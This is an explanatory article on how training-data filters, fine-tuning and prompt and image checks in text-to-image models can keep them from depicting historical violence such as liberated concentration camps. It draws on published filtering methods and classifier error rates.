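# How filtering training data can leave image models unable to depict historical violence

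## How an image generator learns what it can draw, and where violence is filtered out

A text-to-image model is a computer program that produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Such models came into wide use in 2022. OpenAI said in *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) that its products generate 4 billion images a week.

Image generators learn from very large collections of captioned images, mostly taken from the web, which contains pornography, gore and hate. Developers often remove some of this material before training, which is called data filtering. They may also check prompts and finished pictures while the model is in use, which is called deployment filtering. Either practice can affect a request for a picture of a massacre, a lynching or a liberated concentration camp. Deployment filtering blocks some of what a model produces without changing the model, while data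 filtering changes what the model can produce. This difference matters for historical subjects because the event often consisted of violence, and a picture of a massacre with no dead in it doesn't show what happened.

### Learning from captioned images

One well-documented training set is LAION-5B, a public collection that the German non-profit LAION released in 2022. In *Models All The Way Down*, Buschek and Thorp traced how it was made. The developers started from Common Crawl, a regularly updated copy of a large part of the web, and looked for images with alt text, the short description that a web page can attach to an image for people who use screen readers. They then kept the pairs whose text and image matched well enough.

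LAION's developers used CLIP, an OpenAI model, to measure how well each image matched its caption. *GLIDE* (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2021) explains that one part of CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers and the other does the same for a caption. Training raises the dot product of the two lists when the image and caption belong together and lowers it when they do not. The developers set the minimum similarity at 0.26 to 0.28, depending on the caption's language. Buschek and Thorp calculate that a minimum 0.01 higher would have removed about 937 million more pairs.

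This step can remove historical photographs even though it doesn't screen for violence. An archive scan whose alt text is a catalogue number would probably score badly and be removed before any safety filter ran.

Most current generators learn from such pairs by diffusion. Google's *Imagen 4 Model Card* (2025) describes latent diffusion, a variant that works on a compressed form of the image, as the "de facto standard" for image and video models. During training, a program takes a captioned photograph and adds random noise to it, from a little to so much that only static remains. The network receives the noisy picture, the noise level and the caption, and estimates the noise that was added. The program computes the squared difference between this estimate and the actual noise, and adjusts the network's parameters to reduce it. It repeats this process many millions of times with other photographs.

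The program draws a picture by reversing this process. It starts from pure noise, has the network predict the noise, removes part of it, and repeats until a clean picture is left. Because the starting noise contains no photograph, everything in the result comes from what the network learned about how pictures with such captions tend to look.

Most diffusion models also exaggerate the effect of the caption. In a late stage of training, Nichol and colleagues replaced a fifth of the captions with blank text, so that their network learned to predict noise without a caption as well as with one. At drawing time the program computes both predictions and combines them:

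prediction used = prediction without caption + *s* × (prediction with caption − prediction without caption)

The guidance scale *s* is 1 or more. At 1, the formula gives the ordinary prediction with the caption. Higher values push the picture further towards whatever distinguishes images with that caption from images in general.

Some image generators use other designs. The first version of OpenAI's DALL-E built an image as a sequence of codes, predicting each from the ones before it. Some newer generators are part of larger models that also handle text. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes the company's image generator as embedded in the GPT-4o chat model, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) is a similar case. These systems also learn from examples, so they too should struggle to draw subjects missing from their training data.

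### Why a missing subject is hard to draw

If a training set contains no photographs of corpses, training never penalizes the network for a bad prediction on such a picture, so its parameters never adjust to how a dead body lies on the ground. The missing images also affect what the network associates with words. "Massacre" may still appear in captions for memorial plaques, film posters or portraits of generals. Guidance amplifies whatever those images have in common, so a prompt containing the word steers the output towards plaques and portraits.

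A filtered model may still be able to draw some of what was removed, though with difficulty, because image models can combine things they learned separately into a scene they never saw. The model that Nichol and colleagues built, for example, could draw a corgi in a bow tie and a birthday hat. Developers know that this ability can undo some of a filter's effect. Black Forest Labs, the German company behind the FLUX image models, names the combining of lawful features into an unlawful picture as one of the risks it tries to limit in *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026). Friedrich, Helff and colleagues likewise conclude in *No Safe Dose* (2026) that filtering alone does not eliminate unsafe images from a model's output. It is less clear that a model can reconstruct a particular atrocity this way, because a real place on a real day has details that general images of fences, uniforms and thin men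 do not supply.

### Four points of control

*Safety and Fairness for Content Moderation in Generative Models* (Hao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) sorts the available controls into changes to the training data, changes to the model, and filters on inputs and outputs. A developer can therefore stop violent content at four points: the training data, the model, the prompt, and the finished image.

Hao and colleagues write that leaving a type of material out of the training set may substantially limit a model's ability to produce it. Training sets are too large for people to sort by hand. Buschek and Thorp calculate that one person working normal hours would need 781 years to look at every image in the LAION-5B dataset for one second each. Developers instead use a classifier, a model that scores each image for a category such as graphic violence, and remove every image that scores above a threshold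 they choose.

A classifier's recall is the share of violent images it catches, and its precision is the share of images flagged for removal that are violent. If a collection has 1,000 violent images and the classifier flags 1,200 images, 900 of them violent, its recall is 90 percent and its precision is 75 percent. The other 300 flagged images are false positives, or acceptable images wrongly flagged. Lowering the threshold catches more violent images but usually flags more harmless ones too.

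Hao and colleagues define graphic violence as extreme and realistic acts of violence, blood, body parts or viscera, with no exception for historical images. A classifier that applied this definition perfectly could still remove many atrocity photographs, such as pictures of corpses in a camp. These removals would not be false positives, so a more accurate classifier would not prevent them.

Whether a model can depict violence also depends on which categories its developer filters. The label NSFW, "not safe for work", usually means sexual content and only sometimes includes violence. Black Forest Labs writes in the model card for *FLUX.2 dev* that it filtered the training data for several NSFW categories, which it elsewhere lists as nude and pornographic material, with no mention of violence. Google lists "unsafe, violent, or low-quality images" among the material it removed before training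 Imagen 4.

A developer can also alter a model that has already learned a subject. The usual method is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a smaller set of images. Another is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts the model based on people's ratings of its outputs. Black Forest Labs describes its fine-tuning as "suppressing certain concepts in the trained model" and uses it against sexual abuse imagery and fake intimate pictures of real people.

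The simplest prompt filter checks the words against a list of forbidden terms. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025), a benchmark for testing safety measures, contrasts such lists with classifiers that work on a numerical representation of the whole prompt and so do not depend on single words. Those classifiers perform poorly on kinds of risky content missing from their training data. Some newer filters use a general language model to apply a written policy. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes one that can reject a request before it reaches the image generator.

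The last check runs on the finished image before the user sees it. In the same product, OpenAI uses a separate model to check the image against its policies and withhold it if it breaks them. Image classifiers can both check finished images and filter training data. Google built one, ShieldGemma 2, to detect dangerous, sexually explicit and violent content.

The last two filtering points are weak for open-weight models, whose parameters are public, because anyone can download, run and modify them. Black Forest Labs supplies filters with its open-weight models and requires their use in the licence, but acknowledges that people can run the models without its oversight or suitable safeguards. Every copy keeps the effects of the training data and fine-tuning, at least until someone retrains it. The company also filters for violence and gore on its own hosted services, so the same FLUX model may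 draw a battlefield on a home computer but fail to deliver it through the company's website.

### Refusal, inability and suppression

When a user asks for a violent historical scene and does not get it, at least one of three failures has occurred.

Refusal means that the system declines or blocks a request that the underlying model could fulfil. The user sees a message, a blank space or no image. In *Gemini Flash 2.5 Image (nano-banana) Safety Filtering Problem*, a post on a Google developer forum, TKR_Josh reported getting the reply "Sorry, I am unable to help you with that" with every available safety setting switched off. "Unable" in such a message is a polite formula and doesn't indicate what the model can draw. Refusals follow from policy, which a company can change without retraining the generator. When OpenAI put image generation into GPT-4o in March 2025, its head of model behavior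 wrote in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* that the company was moving away from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas" towards narrower rules aimed at real-world harm.

Inability means that the model cannot produce the scene because it never learned how. The system detects no problem, so it shows no message and gives the user a wrong or bland picture.

Suppression changes a model, during or after training, to steer it away from a subject it has learned. The user still gets a picture, but one that avoids the subject. When Black Forest Labs had outside testers try to draw forbidden sexual images out of its models, it asked the people labelling the results to record whether the model had evaded the request by ignoring the prompt, cropping the image or obscuring the offending part. A model could avoid showing violence in the same ways. Suppression and inability can look the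 same to the user, and telling them apart takes further testing.

### One prompt at four points

A user might give an image generator the prompt "a photograph of prisoners in a newly liberated concentration camp, April 1945". That month, American troops reached Buchenwald and Dachau, and British troops reached Bergen-Belsen. Photographers recorded starving survivors, many of them barely clothed, and large numbers of unburied dead.

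If the developer filtered the training data for violence, the filter probably removed many of those photographs. A filter aimed only at nudity would leave more of them, though it might remove some in which the prisoners or the dead are naked. Pictures of gates, fences, barracks and present-day memorials would mostly remain. A model trained on the remaining images could have learned what barbed wire and striped uniforms look like, but not what starvation did to the people inside. It might answer the prompt with a convincing black-and-white image of healthy-looking men in clean stripes. The model would be unable to show the starvation, and its image would be a sanitized output, one that answers the prompt but leaves out the violence that defined the event. A viewer who does not know the original photographs might think the image is accurate.

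Now suppose the developer kept the photographs in the training data and later fine-tuned the model to avoid gore. This would be suppression, because the model has learned the scene but the fine-tuning steers it away from depicting it. The picture might show an empty yard, a tight crop of two faces, or shapes on the ground too blurred to make out.

A prompt filter that used a list of forbidden terms including "concentration camp" would block the request whatever its purpose. A language model applying a written policy could read the date and the word "liberated" and allow the request as history, or it could reject it as a request for graphic suffering. If it rejects the request, the user sees a message and the generator never runs. This is a refusal if the generator could have drawn the scene, but the user would see the same message if a data filter had left the generator unable to draw it.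 A refusal message is therefore poor evidence that the generator is capable of drawing what was requested.

Even if the prompt passes and the model draws the camp as the photographers found it, with the dead in view, the check on the finished image may classify the picture as gore and withhold it, which is also a refusal. If the user tries again, each attempt produces a somewhat different picture, and the filter is most likely to block the ones closest to the historical photographs. A version with the bodies out of frame gets through. A user who keeps trying may therefore end up with a sanitized image, even though the model had drawn the scene accurately several times.

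Safety evaluations are not usually designed to detect this. OpenAI tested ChatGPT Images 2.5 with prompts written to provoke forbidden images and sorted the results into three groups: safe pictures, blocked pictures, and unsafe pictures that reached the user. Clean uniforms and an empty yard would both count as safe pictures, whether the model had never learned the scene or had learned to avoid it.

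## How violent images are found and removed, and which developers do it

To build a violence filter, developers define violence and collect example images, and the filter then removes images that resemble the examples. OpenAI explained how it built such filters for GLIDE in 2021 and DALL-E 2 in 2022. LAION, whose public datasets were used to train many other models, tagged its images and let users decide which to remove. Since then, developers have mostly disclosed less. Several of the filters they do describe detect only sexual content, so a developer can truthfully report using a safety filter and still train on all the war photographs it collected.

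### GLIDE: weapons, people and hate symbols

OpenAI trained the larger version of GLIDE, with 3.5 billion parameters, on the same data as the first DALL-E and did not release it. The public version had 300 million parameters and its own training set of several hundred million images from the internet. Before training it, Nichol and colleagues filtered out images of people, violent objects and hate symbols.

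The violence filter began as a word search. The developers used CLIP to look through the dataset for images that matched terms such as "weapon" and "violence". They gathered a few hundred examples and counterexamples this way and trained a support vector machine on them. This kind of classifier is much simpler than the neural networks inside CLIP. It works on CLIP's list of numbers for each image and never sees the pixels. For a new image *x* it computes

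score(*x*) = Σ *wᵢ* · exp(−*γ*‖*x* − *xᵢ*‖²) + *b*

Each *xᵢ* is a labelled example. The exponential is close to 1 when the new image is very similar to that example and falls towards 0 as the two become less similar, at a rate set by the constant *γ*. The weight *wᵢ* is positive if the example shows a violent object and negative if it doesn't. An image similar to many violent examples therefore gets a high score, and the filter removes any image that scores above zero. The last term, *b*, shifts every score by the same amount, so it acts as a threshold.

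A classifier with so few examples is unsure about many images. Nichol and colleagues picked out another few hundred images whose scores lay near the dividing line, labelled them by hand, retrained the classifier, and repeated this several times. Researchers call this method active learning, because the classifier's uncertainty determines which images people label next. Nichol and colleagues then adjusted *b* until the filter missed fewer than 1 percent of the violent examples (a recall of more than 99 percent). They tested the filter on a separate batch of 1,024 images and found no misses.

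Those results are weaker than they look. The 99 percent applies to the labelled examples, which came from a CLIP search and from the borderline cases of a classifier built on CLIP. If CLIP did not connect some kind of violence with the search terms, images of it may never have entered the examples, and then they could not count as misses. The batch of 1,024 is also small. Even if it was a random draw, finding no misses is compatible, at the usual 95 percent confidence, with missed images making up as much as about 0.3 percent of the dataset, or almost 900,000 pictures in a collection of 300 million.

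The wording of the category also affects which images are removed. A search for "weapon" leads to pictures of guns and knives, including a musket in a museum case. A photograph of a mass grave may contain no weapon, so whether the filter would have caught it depends on what the other searches found.

The CLIP search found very few relevant images of hate symbols, which the developers took as a sign that their data sources had already filtered them out in some way. They then used a search engine to collect pictures of two symbols prevalent in America, the swastika and the Confederate flag. When they searched for more examples near the filter's cutoff, they found harmless images but no more hate symbols. They tuned this filter, too, to miss fewer than 1 percent of the symbols in the pictures they had collected. Nichol and colleagues expected it to have a strong American and Western bias and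 to leave other hate symbols in the data. The filter detects the symbol regardless of setting, and many photographs of Germany between 1933 and 1945 contain a swastika.

The people filter probably affected historical scenes more than the other two filters. The developers built it the same way, except that they started by labeling several thousand randomly chosen images. They took three crops from each image, at the two ends and the middle of its longer side, ran them through CLIP and averaged the results. An early version missed some people who were poorly lit or partly hidden, and a higher-resolution CLIP model fixed the cases the developers had seen. When they tested the finished generator with prompts designed to provoke misuse, they could not get it to produce a recognizable human. The public GLIDE is therefore weak evidence of what a violence filter does on its own, since a model that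 can't draw people would be unable to depict a massacre even without one.

### DALL-E 2: catching everything at the price of false alarms

OpenAI used the same general method on two categories, graphic violence and sexual content, for DALL-E 2, which was trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images. Graphic violence better describes an image of a body in a ditch, while GLIDE's category, violent objects, better describes one of a rifle over a fireplace.

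The company wrote a specification for each category, collected a few hundred examples and counterexamples, and trained a first classifier. It then used separate procedures to find the classifier's false alarms and its misses.

To find false alarms, OpenAI set the threshold so that the classifier caught nearly all violent images along with many harmless ones, then asked people to label the flagged images. Most were harmless, and the corrected labels helped train the next version of the classifier to avoid the same mistakes. The labellers also saw fewer disturbing images. This procedure could not find violent images that the classifier had missed, because the labellers saw only what it had flagged.

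Violent images that the classifier misses are harder to find because they are scattered among hundreds of millions of pictures that nobody has looked at. OpenAI trained hundreds of versions of the classifier and tested each on a different part of the labelled images, held back from its training, to find known violent images that the classifier tended to classify as harmless. OpenAI then searched the unlabelled data for similar pictures and had people label those as well. With enough processors, the computing took minutes. The search needs a known example to start from, so it would probably miss any kind of violence absent from the labelled images.

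OpenAI ran the classifiers over the whole dataset with a threshold that favoured recall over precision. It preferred losing good images to keeping bad ones, because it could always teach the model something new later by fine-tuning, whereas "it's much harder to make the model forget". Fine-tuning can restore a removed subject. Beaumont (2022) reports in *LAION-5B*, the blog post announcing that dataset, that Clay Mullis, who worked on LAION's data, fine-tuned the public GLIDE model on LAION images and got it to draw people again. Doing the same for a particular massacre would be harder, because someone would first have to gather photographs of it, which are not as easy to find in web collections as pictures of people.

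The DALL-E 2 filters removed about 5 percent of the dataset, and OpenAI acknowledged that most of those images did not violate its content policy. OpenAI gave one figure for both filters, so it is unknown how many of the removed images were violent, or how many of those showed historical violence. The company hoped that better filters would recover some of the lost data, and it later revised its thresholds for DALL-E 3.

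The filters used only the image, so a caption with the name of a camp and a date in April 1945 did not affect whether the photograph stayed.

### LAION's sexual-content score and Q16

LAION tried to remove illegal material from its dataset of 5.85 billion image-text pairs, but it tagged other potentially offensive images and left them in. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) explain in *LAION-5B* that they wanted researchers to be able to study these images and use them to develop better filters, and that each user could decide what to exclude. They advised against using the dataset for products, and warned that deleting every tagged image would not make it safe for that purpose.

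They used two classifiers for the tagging. One, which they call NSFW, detects pornographic and sexualized content. To train it, they collected more than 682,000 images in five classes: "neutral", "drawing", "porn", "hentai" and "sexy". The last three count as unsafe. None of the classes covers violence, so the closest fit for a photograph of a firing squad would be "neutral". The finished classifier is a small neural network on top of CLIP that gives each image a score between 0 and 1, which LAION calls *p_unsafe*. Beaumont reports an accuracy of 96.1 percent on a hand-labelled test of 3,000 images, half of them safe.

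*Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets* (Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting, 2022) introduced the other classifier, Q16, to help people document datasets. It is named after Question 16 in a questionnaire for dataset creators. The question covers far more than sexual content, since it asks whether the data might be "offensive, insulting, threatening, or might otherwise cause anxiety" to someone viewing it directly.

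Q16 learned from a psychological research collection, the Socio-Moral Image Database. It has 2,941 images of subjects that include harm, discrimination and exploitation, and 2,716 people had rated them on a scale from immoral to moral. Schramowski and colleagues took images with an average rating below 2.5 out of 5 as inappropriate and those above 3.5 as counterexamples. They left CLIP itself unchanged. What they trained was a pair of numerical vectors of the kind CLIP produces for a sentence, *z*₁ for inappropriate images and *z*₂ for the rest. For a new image *x*, Q16 measures the similarity to each and converts the two into a probability:

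P(inappropriate) = exp(sim(*x*, *z*₁)) / [exp(sim(*x*, *z*₁)) + exp(sim(*x*, *z*₂))]

About 60 example images were enough to bring Q16's accuracy above 90 percent, and the best version reached 96.3 percent, with a recall of 0.97 and a precision of 0.95. These figures measure how well Q16 predicts the raters' judgments, and Schramowski and colleagues caution that it may mainly mirror the raters' moral views. The raters were also judging what a picture showed, so a news photograph of a murder could easily score as badly as a picture made to celebrate one.

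*Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023) reports that Q16 performs poorly on images of explicit nudity because the rated images include almost none. The project's researchers paired Q16 with a separate nudity detector.

The sexual-content score flagged 3 percent of LAION-5B, or roughly 180 million images. Beaumont reports that, at a threshold of 0.5, it flagged 2.9 percent of the images with English captions, 3.3 percent of those with captions in other languages and 3 percent of those with no identifiable language. Schuhmann and colleagues show a word cloud of the most frequent subjects among the English-language images that Q16 flagged. Pornography, weapons, violence, terror, murder, slavery, racism and hate are prominent in it. The researchers note that Q16 can also flag Halloween costumes, zombies, and pictures from films and games.

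Schramowski and colleagues counted the images Q16 flagged in two smaller datasets that computer scientists use to train image recognition. It flagged 40,501 of 1,331,167 images in ImageNet, or 3.0 percent, and 43,395 of 1,743,042 in OpenImages, or 2.5 percent. The largest groups of flagged images in ImageNet were gas masks, guillotines and revolvers. Q16 also flagged swastikas on military uniforms, people in Ku Klux Klan robes, burning buildings and dead animals. The similarity to LAION's 3 percent is a coincidence of thresholds and datasets, since the two tools detect largely different things.

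Schramowski and colleagues advise against deleting images solely because Q16 flags them. They meant the tool to show dataset creators what their datasets contain, with a person checking the results. Using it as an automatic filter would remove much of the visual record of slavery and war along with the gore.

In practice the sexual-content score was easier to use. The information that Schuhmann and colleagues list for each image-text pair includes the NSFW score and a watermark score but no Q16 score. A developer who wanted to filter for violence would have had to download the images and run Q16, which is open source, or another classifier. *UnsafeBench* (2024), a comparison of image safety classifiers, describes LAION's detector as finding mainly sexual images and nudity. It also covers a classifier with separate outputs for sexually explicit, violent, shocking, hateful and political images,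 trained on just 800 labelled pictures from image generators.

The score can't replace a hate filter either. *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023) examined the captions in a sample of LAION's English-language data with a program that detects hateful, aggressive and targeted language. Removing every image for which the score was above 0.5 removed some of the hateful captions, but not all of them.

### Re-LAION and the Stable Diffusion models

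In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained links to child sexual abuse material. LAION withdrew the dataset, matched its links and images against lists from child protection organizations, and removed 2,236 links (LAION, 2024). In August 2024 it published the revised dataset, Re-LAION-5B, in two versions that differ in how much other material they leave out.

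The "research" version drops images with a sexual-content score (*p_unsafe*) above 0.95 if a filter using keywords from child protection organizations also flags their text. This removed about 65 million pairs, or 1.121 percent of the original dataset. The "research-safe" version drops every image that scores above 0.45, which removed 176 million pairs, or 3.044 percent. LAION revised the dataset for safety but did not add a filter for violence.

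Other users have set the threshold lower. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026), a study of models that draw a picture in only a few steps, uses 0.2 on a subset called LAION-Pop and treats this as conservative. More than 90 percent of the images there score below 0.2, so the filter may have removed up to a tenth. LAION-Pop differs from the full LAION-5B, so the shares are not strictly comparable. Still, filtering with LAION's NSFW score can remove 1 percent of the images or several times that, depending on the threshold, which developers don't always publish.

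Stability AI trained its first Stable Diffusion models on subsets of LAION-5B, including LAION-Aesthetic, 120 million images that a simple model had selected for their looks. For the 2.x versions, the company removed images with high sexual-content scores. Stable Diffusion 2, sometimes cited as a model with a heavily filtered training set, was heavily filtered for nudity. It is a poor example of filtering for violence, because a photograph of clothed corpses in a street should get a low sexual-content score and stay in. If the model draws such a scene badly, the cause is more likely something else, plausibly the selection for looks, since few people would call a picture of corpses attractive.

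It is unclear whether Stability AI filtered the training data for SDXL, a later model, because the company disclosed little. Wu and colleagues guessed in 2024 that it had. Kamachee and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that the company appears to have gone back to training on NSFW content. Both are inferences from outside the company, and the dispute is mostly about sexual images. Even if Stability AI did filter the data, violent photographs would have stayed in, provided it filtered the same way as before.

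### MONET and the rule that any detector can remove an image

*MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent public dataset from researchers at the company Jasper. They started with 2.9 billion image-text pairs from existing collections, mostly LAION and a similar dataset called COYO, and ended with 103.8 million. They document every stage, so readers can see how much of the loss comes from safety filters.

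The safety stage began with 121.1 million images. Aubin and colleagues first dropped LAION images that were absent from the safe version of Re-LAION, which removed 1.29 million. They then ran three NSFW detectors, two public ones and one of their own, and deleted any image that at least one detector flagged. That removed another 1.19 million and left 118.6 million, a reduction of 2.1 percent over both steps. As a last check, they looked through the 100 pictures in the dataset most similar to a few known NSFW images and found nothing harmful.

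Deleting an image when any one detector flags it raises recall, but it also combines the false positives of all the detectors. Aubin and colleagues openly accept this. They write that many of the images one public detector rejected were only mildly unsafe or not clearly unsafe, and that the other's borderline cases included nude sculptures and paintings. These examples concern nudity, and they mention no category for violence when describing the detectors. This account is therefore not evidence that MONET's safety filters removed war photographs on purpose, although a detector with a high rate of false positives may well have caught some.

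Other filtering stages removed far more images. Aubin and colleagues discarded LAION and COYO images smaller than 512 by 512 pixels and those that scored below 5.0 on an automatic rating of visual appeal. About 91 million of some 2.8 billion images, or 3 percent, remained. A small, grainy scan of an old press photograph could fail either test.

Later they removed images from a list of stock-photo providers, as a precaution about the images' origin. The list includes photo and news agencies. Of the images, 174,541 had a Getty address, 6,428 came from Reuters and 4,956 from Agence France-Presse. Agencies like these took many of the best-known photographs of modern wars, and this step removed their own copies from MONET regardless of what the pictures showed. Most of Getty's pictures have nothing to do with war, though, and copies of agency photographs on other websites would have passed the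 filter.

### What developers report today

MONET's developers are unusual in explaining their methods. *Haste Makes Waste?* notes that developers of image models usually do not disclose detailed information about their training data. Some at least state what they remove.

The clearest statement about filtering violence comes from the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, which collected billions of image-text pairs for its model Qwen-Image and filtered them in seven stages. According to the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), the first stage included an NSFW filter to exclude "sexual, violent, or other offensive material". The report describes the filter only in that sentence and gives no threshold or definition of "violent", so readers can't tell whether a photograph of a field hospital would count as violent.

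*HiDream-O1-Image* (2026), the technical report on another image model, is vaguer, mentioning a ready-made NSFW classifier that removes "potentially inappropriate images". These might include violent images or only sexual ones, depending on the classifier's training data.

Both teams also filter for quality, as Aubin and colleagues did. The Qwen team discards images that are blurry, too dark or too bright, and HiDream's developers discard those that are visually unappealing or heavily compressed. Press and amateur photographs from wars often have these faults.

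The table shows what developers report removing before training, and it includes the statements by Google and Black Forest Labs described earlier. "Unclear" means the developer uses a general term that may or may not cover the category.

| Model or dataset | Violence | Sexual content | Hate symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLIDE, public version | Yes, "violent objects" | No separate filter, but a filter for all people | Yes, swastika and Confederate flag |
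| DALL-E 2 | Yes | Yes | Not among its two categories |
| LAION-5B | No, only documented with Q16 | No, only tagged | No, only documented with Q16 |
| Re-LAION-5B, "research-safe" | No filter named | Yes | No filter named |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | No filter named | Yes | No filter named |
| SDXL | Little disclosed | Little disclosed, and outside researchers disagree | Little disclosed |
| Imagen 4 | Yes | Unclear ("unsafe") | Unclear ("unsafe") |
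| Qwen-Image | Yes | Yes | Unclear ("other offensive material") |
| FLUX.2 dev | Not in its list | Yes | Not in its list |
| HiDream-O1-Image | Unclear ("NSFW") | Probably ("NSFW") | Unclear ("NSFW") |
| MONET | No category named | Yes | No category named |

Four of the eleven have a clear "yes" for violence, and two of those four are early OpenAI models. Each "yes" is based on the developer's own description, and no developer says how many violent images it removed.

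The number of images flagged could vary greatly with the choice of classifier, as an experiment by Friedrich and colleagues shows. To prepare their training data, they ran LlavaGuard, a recent classifier that combines an image model with a language model, over 7.94 million images. It sorts unsafe images into nine categories, including "Violence, Harm, or Cruelty" and others for hate, for weapons and drugs, and for disasters and emergencies. A photograph of a bombed city could fit more than one of these. LlavaGuard flagged 96,000 images, 1.2 percent of the total, and weapons accounted for 37.5 percent of those flagged.

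Friedrich and colleagues also tried a stricter rule, adding three classifiers and discarding every image that any of the four flagged. This removed 14.7 percent of the images, or about 1.17 million, which was twelve times as many as LlavaGuard alone removed from the same set. A developer using either rule could report that it had removed unsafe images. These shares cover all kinds of unsafe content, not only violence, and they do not apply to web photographs because the images came from image generators.

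## Why historical photographs are caught by the filters

Most violence filters use only an image's pixels, which do not show why a photograph was taken or is being shown. In 1916 a mob in Waco, Texas, tortured and burned a Black teenager named Jesse Washington, and a local photographer took pictures to sell as postcards. The NAACP, an American civil rights organization, printed some of them in its magazine to campaign against lynching. A classifier would give the postcard and the magazine picture much the same violence score.

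A filter can remove photographs that fit the developer's definition of violence, as well as historical photographs that contain no violence but resemble ones that do.

### Corpses and wounds

*SafeVision* (2025), a paper on an image classifier that follows written policies, lists "war and combat scenes" under violence, along with torture, homicide and injuries or harm to people. Like the definition by Hao and colleagues, the list makes no exception for historical images, so even a photograph of nurses with wounded soldiers would count as violent.

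Classifiers apply such definitions unevenly. *UnsafeBench* rates them by F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier. On violent images from LAION-5B, Q16 scored 0.69 and GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that answers questions about pictures, scored 0.77. Three researchers labelled the test images using the same written definitions, and their agreement on what was unsafe was 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. Some atrocity photographs therefore probably get through a violence filter, and which ones do may be partly luck.

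Filters may also remove pictures taken before any violence began. *VModA* (2025), a paper on image moderation, reports that vision-language models, which take both pictures and text as input, often classified protest photographs as violent even when the dataset rated their violence between 0 and 0.1. Their outputs included the explanation that people could easily associate a normal protest with conflict. A filter might reject a photograph of marchers setting out from Selma in 1965, or of students sitting in Tiananmen Square in May 1989, for the same reason.

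### Weapons and symbols

Q16's results on ImageNet suggest that the object in a picture can strongly influence whether a classifier flags it. ImageNet has about 1,300 pictures in each category, and Schramowski and colleagues found that Q16 flagged 797 pictures of gas masks, 783 of guillotines and 725 of revolvers, more than half of each category. It did so even though, for this run, the researchers had limited its examples of inappropriate images to those with an average moral rating below 1.5 out of 5. It also flagged 554 pictures of ticks and 397 of spiders, which suggests that it partly detects whatever people find unpleasant.

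Gas masks and rifles are common in photographs of the First World War, including those of soldiers eating, writing letters or waiting. A filter that flags images showing this equipment could remove these scenes along with pictures of the dead.

Symbols raise a similar problem. *SafeVision* lists the swastika, SS runes, the Confederate flag and the Ku Klux Klan hood under hate, as examples of images "expressing or promoting hate based on identity". The definition concerns what an image expresses, but a classifier trained on such examples will probably learn to detect the symbols themselves. The swastika flag was Germany's national flag from 1935 to 1945, so it appears in ordinary photographs of streets, schools, post offices and sports events, as well as in pictures of rallies and deportations. Many of these photographs are evidence against the regime and do not promote hate.

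*UnsafeBench* tested Q16 and GPT-4V on images gathered by searching for hateful content, some from the web and some from image generators. Q16 wrongly flagged 16.6 percent of the harmless images and missed 30.6 percent of the hateful ones. GPT-4V missed fewer hateful images (14.4 percent) but wrongly flagged more harmless ones (42.5 percent). Both models missed the same 58 hateful images, including one of a tattooed swastika. A developer who filters with either model could therefore lose many documentary photographs of Nazi Germany and still train on images of neo-Nazi tattoos.

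The harmless images in this test came from searches for hateful material, so they were probably harder to classify than the average web picture. Error rates on a whole web collection should be much lower, but documentary photographs of Nazi Germany are hard to classify in the same way as the test images.

### Nudity

A filter for sexual content can remove photographs of the naked dead in the camps, as well as photographs from other wars. One of the best-known pictures of the Vietnam War, from June 1972, shows nine-year-old Phan Thi Kim Phuc running naked down a road after a napalm attack. Facebook deleted posts of it in 2016 under its rules on nudity, then restored them after protests because of the picture's historical importance. A filter that scores pixels can't take that history into account as Facebook's staff could, and developers have strong reasons to filter images of naked children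 strictly.

There seems to be no published test of classifiers on these photographs. The closest evidence comes from art. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (Riccio, Curto and colleagues, 2024) tested three publicly available classifiers on 143 contemporary works that social media platforms had censored and 3,173 nudes from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of art. It treated all of the art as safe, so every flag counted as a false positive.

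The classifiers flagged between 21.5 and 47.9 percent of the censored works and 7.4 to 35.8 percent of the WikiArt nudes. The classifier with the fewest false positives was more permissive overall, since it also caught the least pornography, flagging 72.2 percent of a third collection. The classifiers generally flagged older art more often. OpenNSFW2, a version of a Yahoo classifier, flagged 50.8 percent of female nudes from before 1800 and 20.6 percent of those from 2000 onwards.

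The three classifiers also often flagged different works. All three flagged 81 of the WikiArt nudes, or 2.6 percent, while 1,252, or 39 percent, were flagged by at least one. For the censored works, the figures were 3.5 and 62 percent. Under MONET's rule that any one detector can remove an image, these three classifiers would have removed more than a third of the WikiArt nudes.

Riccio and colleagues tried to fix the problem by training the classifiers further on art and pornography. All three then correctly classified more than 95 percent of new images from WikiArt and from the pornography collection. But they recognized only about 60 percent of the censored works as safe, and the further training lowered the most permissive classifier's share from 78.5 to 57.9 percent. The researchers concluded that visual information might not be enough to tell these works from pornography.

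The researchers got better results by using CLIP to compare each picture with phrases such as "Fine Art Nudity" and "Obscene Nudity". This method recognized 84.7 percent of the censored works and 97.9 percent of the WikiArt nudes, though it caught only 82.8 percent of the pornography. The phrases described only the two categories, so the method still had no information about who had made a picture or when. A caption such as "Bergen-Belsen, April 1945" would supply that kind of information, but they did not test captions.

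A sexual-content filter can remove pictures of people who are not naked. In *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) tested three classifiers, including the one LAION supplied with LAION-5B, on ordinary photographs that they treated as safe. At a threshold of 0.7, LAION's classifier wrongly flagged 7.5 percent of the photographs of people in a collection from the web and 2.1 percent in a second collection. It flagged only one of 11,685 pictures without people.

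Most of the errors involved women. In the web collection, LAION's classifier flagged 18.5 percent of the photographs of only women and 0.7 percent of those of only men. When Leu and colleagues covered parts of the pictures to see which areas affected the score, women's faces had the most effect. The safety-check classifier in Stable Diffusion 1.5 flagged 9.1 percent of the photographs of children. Many of the children the three classifiers flagged were babies wearing only a diaper or no clothes.

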